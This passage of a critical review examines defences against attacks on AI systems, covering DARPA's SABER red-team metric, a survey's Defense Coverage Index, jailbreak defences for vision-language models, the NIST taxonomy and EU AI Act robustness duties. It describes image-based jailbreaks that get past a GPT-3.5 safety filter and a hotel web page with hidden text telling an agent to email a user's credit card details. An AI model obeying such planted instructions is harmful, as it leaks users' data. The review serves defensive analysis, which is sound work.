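DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team rather than a general defence. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced the 24-month effort, in which the team will attack its own side's autonomous ground vehicles and drones to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of such systems in the field remain largely unknown because researchers have mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions. Language models are again out of scope, as DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states.

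SABER's main score also covers the attacker's effort, which GARD had treated as a secondary measure. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. For drones, Bastian's slides use the mission failure rate as performance under attack. That would give more damaging attacks lower scores, so he presumably meant the success rate.

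Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, so that P is 0.5, while T is 0.6 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 2. If the team learns to prepare the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 3. This 50% improvement exceeds Bastian's 40% goal for the final experiment, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

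## Frameworks that protect the whole system

SABER's red team will attack whole vehicles, and defenders can work on whole systems too. They can limit the damage a model does when somebody fools it, instead of making the model harder to fool. A rule that an assistant may never email strangers works the same way whether a web page, a picture or a recording misled the assistant. Such limits are therefore promising candidates for a defence that covers many domains.

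### Signal, noise and bandwidth

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, offer a general theory of why limits on the system should work better than changes to the model. They treat a multimodal model as a communication channel and borrow the Shannon–Hartley theorem from telecommunications:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

For a radio link, C is the highest rate at which the link can carry information reliably, B is the width of its frequency band, and S and N are the signal power and the noise power. In the adapted version, S is the task-related meaning the model can extract from an input, N is anything that distorts that meaning, and B is the actions and data flows that the system permits. Faint changes to a picture raise N. Writing a harmful request inside a picture, where a text filter won't detect it, lowers S. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant misuse its email tool exploits B.

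Sun's group sorted 42 attacks on models and 31 attacks on systems this way, and reports that all 229 papers in its survey fit the scheme. Papers would easily fit categories this broad, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. Some of the placements also look strained. For example, a request written inside a picture works only if the model can read it, so the signal has evidently got through.

The main argument is about "harm capacity", the highest rate at which an attacker can make the system do unauthorised things. Sun and colleagues assume that it follows the same formula, with S/N now measuring the strength of the attack. If B is 1 and S/N is 1,000, harm capacity is about 9.97. A defence inside the model that halves S/N lowers this to 8.97, a cut of 10%. Against an attack with an S/N of one million, the same defence cuts harm capacity by only 5%. Halving B always halves harm capacity,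 and setting B to zero removes it, however strong the attack.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on harm following a formula for noisy channels, and the group gives no measurements showing that it does. The symbols also change meaning. In most of the paper, the attacker adds noise and a high S/N is good, but in this argument a high S/N means a strong attack. In the group's table of defences, a safety filter raises B, but in the theorem, defenders lower it.

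Another problem is that the proposed measure of B, the entropy of the permitted actions, reflects how many options an attacker has but not how harmful they are. An assistant with 16 equally likely actions scores 4 bits, and an assistant with only one scores 0, even if that action is to delete every file.

The argument is strongest when B is zero for a particular action, and we don't need information theory to show it. An assistant with no email tool can't send email, whatever an attacker shows it.

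### What the Defense Coverage Index measures

To compare defences, Sun and colleagues propose a Defense Coverage Index (DCI):

DCI = number of attacks the defence handles well enough / number of attacks tested.

The tester decides what counts as "well enough" for each use. In one experiment, CLIP matched pictures with captions correctly 77.9% of the time without an attack. A defence passed if it kept accuracy above 50% and above the level with no defence. The table shows three of the seven defences tested. LanguageTool is a spelling and grammar checker.

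| What the attacker altered | No defence | LanguageTool | JPEG compression | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 61.8% | 63.5% | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| Picture | 28.8% | 28.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| Both, separately | 17.0% | 17.5% | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Both, in coordination | 6.6% | 7.3% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| **DCI** | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Adding LanguageTool to JPEG compression doubled the index, although it raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. JPEG alone was 0.3 points below one threshold and exactly at another. If the required accuracy were 52% instead of 50%, the combination would score 0.75. Even with the combination's perfect score, CLIP was wrong almost half the time under the coordinated attack.

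The index therefore measures a defence's scope at a level of protection the tester chooses. It also weights all attacks equally, so a tester could raise a defence's score by adding near-copies of an attack the defence already stops.

A real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Sun's group recognises this elsewhere in the paper, describing defence as a game in which the defender minimises the harm from the worst attack. But the index averages over attacks, so a defence can score 0.8 while failing completely against one of five attacks.

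Some printed scores also break the group's own rules. One detector of prompt injections checks whether a model still gives a known answer after reading the suspicious text. To pass against an attack, it needed an F1 score above 0.85, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. It raised no false alarms, so its F1 score is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of attacks detected. Its two highest detection rates were 77% and 63%, which give F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.77. It therefore passed on one attack out of five and should have a DCI of 0.20, but the paper prints 0.80. The paper also prints 1.00 for a detector of poisoned training data that should have 0.67.

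### Do limits on the system cover more attacks?

Sun and colleagues conclude from tests of 15 defences that limits on the system protect against more kinds of attack than changes to the model or its inputs. They calculated the index separately for each family of attacks, so there is no single figure for comparing the two approaches across all families.

The best evidence comes from altered pictures meant to jailbreak MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model. The attacks succeeded on 47.5% to 85% of 40 harmful instructions, depending on how much the attacker could change the picture. JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 22.5% to 35%. A safety filter that read the model's answers reduced it to 2.5% to 5%, or one or two instructions. The filter worked about as well when the attacker could change pixels without limit. That makes sense, because a harmful answer looks much the same to the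 filter however the attacker obtained it.

But the filter is itself a language model, GPT-3.5, instructed to judge whether an answer is safe, so it can make mistakes and attackers can target it. When the harmful request was written inside the picture, 30% of attacks on MiniGPT-4 and 8% of attacks on GPT-4o still got past the filter. The filter was also instructed to flag legal, financial and health advice, which could block many harmless answers, and the group reports no false-alarm rate.

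The tests of prompt injection do measure false alarms. GPT-3.5 had to identify spam among text messages, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. A simple language-model filter stopped every attack but also flagged 69% of the harmless messages, perhaps because ordinary messages contain requests such as "please call me". The group's own filter, which counts the tasks in a message, flagged 33% of them. DataSentinel, a detector trained for this job, caught every attack and flagged 1% of the harmless messages.

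These attacks already existed, and the group doesn't describe redesigning them to get past each defence. The best scores might therefore not hold under adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

None of the tested defences removed a permission, restricted a tool or required a person's approval, although the theorem applies best to these limits. The experiments mostly compared methods of cleaning inputs against language models that act as guards. The group may still be right about limits on the system, but its tests don't show that.

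### Compartments and an off switch

Sun and colleagues also recommend dividing a system into compartments with few privileges and narrow connections between them. They cite a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single altered picture in one agent's memory started a jailbreak that spread through the rest. Compartments could slow such a spread in any domain because they restrict connections regardless of what travels along them.

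If everything else fails, the system would shut itself down permanently. One proposed trigger is the share of harmful answers among the last K high-risk requests. With K set to 100 and a threshold of 5%, the system would shut down once five of the last 100 high-risk requests had produced harmful answers.

The group claims that this rule limits the worst expected harm, but the rule counts harmful answers without weighing how bad each one is. An assistant that emails out a customer database has already done the damage, even if only one answer in a hundred has been harmful. The rule also depends on a monitor that recognises harmful answers. An attacker could also trigger the shutdown on purpose to put the service out of action. Sun's group accepts the loss of service to prevent a catastrophe, which is reasonable for some systems but probably not for a hospital's.

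### Three layers for text and pictures

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unified defence against jailbreaks, with three layers that check the input, supervise the answer and retrain the model. Two of the three act on or around a running model, but the defence depends more on the input than its name suggests.

| Layer | Main method | What text requires | What pictures require |
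|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Compare the model's answers to altered copies of the input | Reworded or translated copies | Copies with changes to the image |
| Generation | Steer the answer towards safety and review it | A reviewer for the written answer | The same reviewer, sometimes with a text description of the picture |
| Parameters | Train the model to prefer safe answers under attack | Jailbreak prompts with safe replies | Attacks that combine pictures and text |

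Like SmoothLLM, the perception layer relies on attacks being fragile, but it checks for disagreement among the answers instead of taking a vote. JailGuard, which detects attacks this way in both text and images, has 19 ways of altering the input. Persuasive paraphrases would probably be a problem here too. The layer would also measure how sensitive the model is to the input, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have that access.

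The generation layer is the easiest to share because the answer is text whether the request came as words or as a picture. But some models refuse a harmful request in words and comply when it comes in a picture. ECSO converts the picture into text so that the language model's ordinary refusals apply. This helps only if the description is accurate, and an altered picture may well produce a wrong one.

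The training layer depends most on the type of input, since training on typed jailbreaks doesn't make an image encoder resistant to altered pixels. The proposal doesn't cover speech, which would need its own altered copies and training examples.

Chen and colleagues derived the three layers from a survey of other researchers' defences, and they don't list a test of the combination among their contributions. Nobody therefore knows yet whether the layers make up for one another's failures or mostly miss the same attacks, as the similar purifiers did.

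### The NIST taxonomy and the EU's legal duty

The official frameworks are broader and far less specific. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses the same five attributes to describe attacks in any domain: the type of AI system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It divides systems into predictive AI, such as a malware detector, and generative AI, such as a chatbot.

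The taxonomy groups attacks mainly by the harm they do. An attack can stop a system from working, corrupt its results or expose private information, and generative systems can also be misused. One method can belong to several groups, and prompt injection appears in all four. Grouping by harm helps an engineer list the threats to a new product, because a hidden instruction in a document might make an assistant leak data or merely make it useless, and the two harms need different safeguards.

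NIST's guidance is voluntary. It covers ways to reduce each kind of attack and the limits of common defences, but Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. They also leave detailed practice to other standards and guides. The 2025 edition's separate section on agent security is less than a page long.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, legally requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must also take suitable measures against poisoned data, tampered components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article applies to every kind of input but sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate. The technical standards that are supposed to supply such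 details are late.

Partly for that reason, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty:

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear. If the standards are delayed again, companies could have a duty to be robust without an agreed way to show that they are.

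The 2026 changes also rely more on product-specific rules. Where a product law already gives equal protection, the European Commission can limit the use of specific AI Act requirements, including those in Article 15. It must specify where these limits apply by 2 August 2027. Machinery moves to its own law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

Even when AI systems share a common duty, how it is checked depends on the type of data. Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside assessor, and the European Union now lists the kinds of AI for which an assessor can be designated. The list has separate codes for structured data, sound, text, and images with video, and another for generative systems. Agents come under "emerging" technologies.

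High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption handles adversarial attacks poorly because an unchanged system gets easier to attack as attack methods improve. A provider might also put off a major repair because it would bring the whole system under the Act.

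### An assistant that can send email

Suppose a company's assistant reads documents, looks at pictures, listens to recorded calls and can send email. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document, alter a picture, or add noise to a recording. Sun and colleagues describe a hotel website with white text on a white background that tells an agent to email the user's credit card details. The agent reads the text correctly, so a better image encoder or speech recogniser wouldn't prevent the attack.

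The table separates the safeguards that work the same way for every input from those that don't.

| Safeguard | Same for all inputs? | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Yes | The assistant may write only to people already in the conversation, and attach only files the user has selected |
| Confirmation | Yes | The user sees the recipient, text and attachments before the email goes out |
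| Logging | Yes | A separate program records what the assistant read and every email it tried to send |
| Rate limit | Yes | The assistant may send five emails an hour |
| Review of outgoing email | Partly | One filter can read the text, but attached pictures and recordings need their own checks |
| Search for hidden instructions | No | Documents need a check for invisible text, pictures need text recognition, and calls need a transcript |
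| Resistance to altered signals | No | Pictures need a hardened encoder, and speech needs one trained against added noise |

The first four limits work for all inputs because they apply to the email, which is the same kind of object whatever input led to it. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce them. If they exist only in the assistant's instructions, an attacker who takes control of the assistant can tell it to ignore them.

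Each of the four covers a different weakness. The permission rule blocks the hotel attack because the attacker's address isn't part of the conversation, but it wouldn't stop a supplier who sends a malicious invoice, since the supplier is already in the conversation. The restriction on attachments would keep other files safe, but the assistant could still copy private information into the text of its reply. Asking the user to confirm each email gives them a chance to notice this. The confirmation window must show the email itself, because a hijacked assistant could write a misleading summary. Even so, users who approve dozens of emails a day may stop reading them.

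A rate limit doesn't prevent an attack, but it limits the damage. If nobody notices a hijacked assistant for eight hours, a limit of five emails an hour means it can send at most 40, compared with 28,800 at one a second. Logging doesn't prevent an attack by itself either, but it helps the company discover the attack and find out which messages were sent.

These rules also need the kind of adaptive testing that Armory's scenarios require. A tester who knows the permission rule will try the supplier's route first.

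Article 15 wouldn't cover an ordinary office assistant, because reading files and sending email aren't high-risk uses in themselves. If the company used the same assistant to rank job applicants, Article 15 probably would cover it.

### Less useful, and still wrong

Limits on a system make it less useful. The permission rule stops the assistant from writing to a new customer, and each confirmation takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. Automatic filters can be worse because they also block harmless messages. At the false-alarm rates in the prompt injection tests, the simple filter would block 690 of every 1,000 harmless messages, the task-counting filter 330 and DataSentinel 10. Sun and colleagues estimate that a filter based on a language model also adds one to three seconds per request, while JPEG compression takes less than a hundredth of a second.

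The limits also don't correct wrong answers. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of an invoice so that the assistant reads €1,000 as €7,000. The assistant writes to the right person, attaches the right file and stays within its hourly limit. The user, who hasn't seen the invoice, approves the email. The company overpays even though all four general safeguards worked as designed.

Defenders of such limits can reply that not every action needs the same restriction. The assistant can read and draft freely, and ask for approval only before it sends something or spends money, because a user can correct a bad draft but can't undo a leak of the inbox. The false alarms in the tests also came from models that had to predict whether a message was hostile. Fixed permissions don't depend on such predictions, so the company knows in advance which legitimate emails they will block and can make exceptions.

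This is a good reply for agents, whose worst failures are usually actions. It also helps with the invoice if the company requires a second check against the original order before any large payment. But it is much weaker when the model's answer is the whole product. A malware detector that labels a harmful program harmless has already failed, although other safeguards on the computer may contain the program, and so has a speech recogniser that produces the wrong transcript. In those cases, engineers still have to harden the model itself, with all the difficulties of adversarial training. KataGo still loses to the ring attack despite a strict system-level limit that allows it to play only legal moves.
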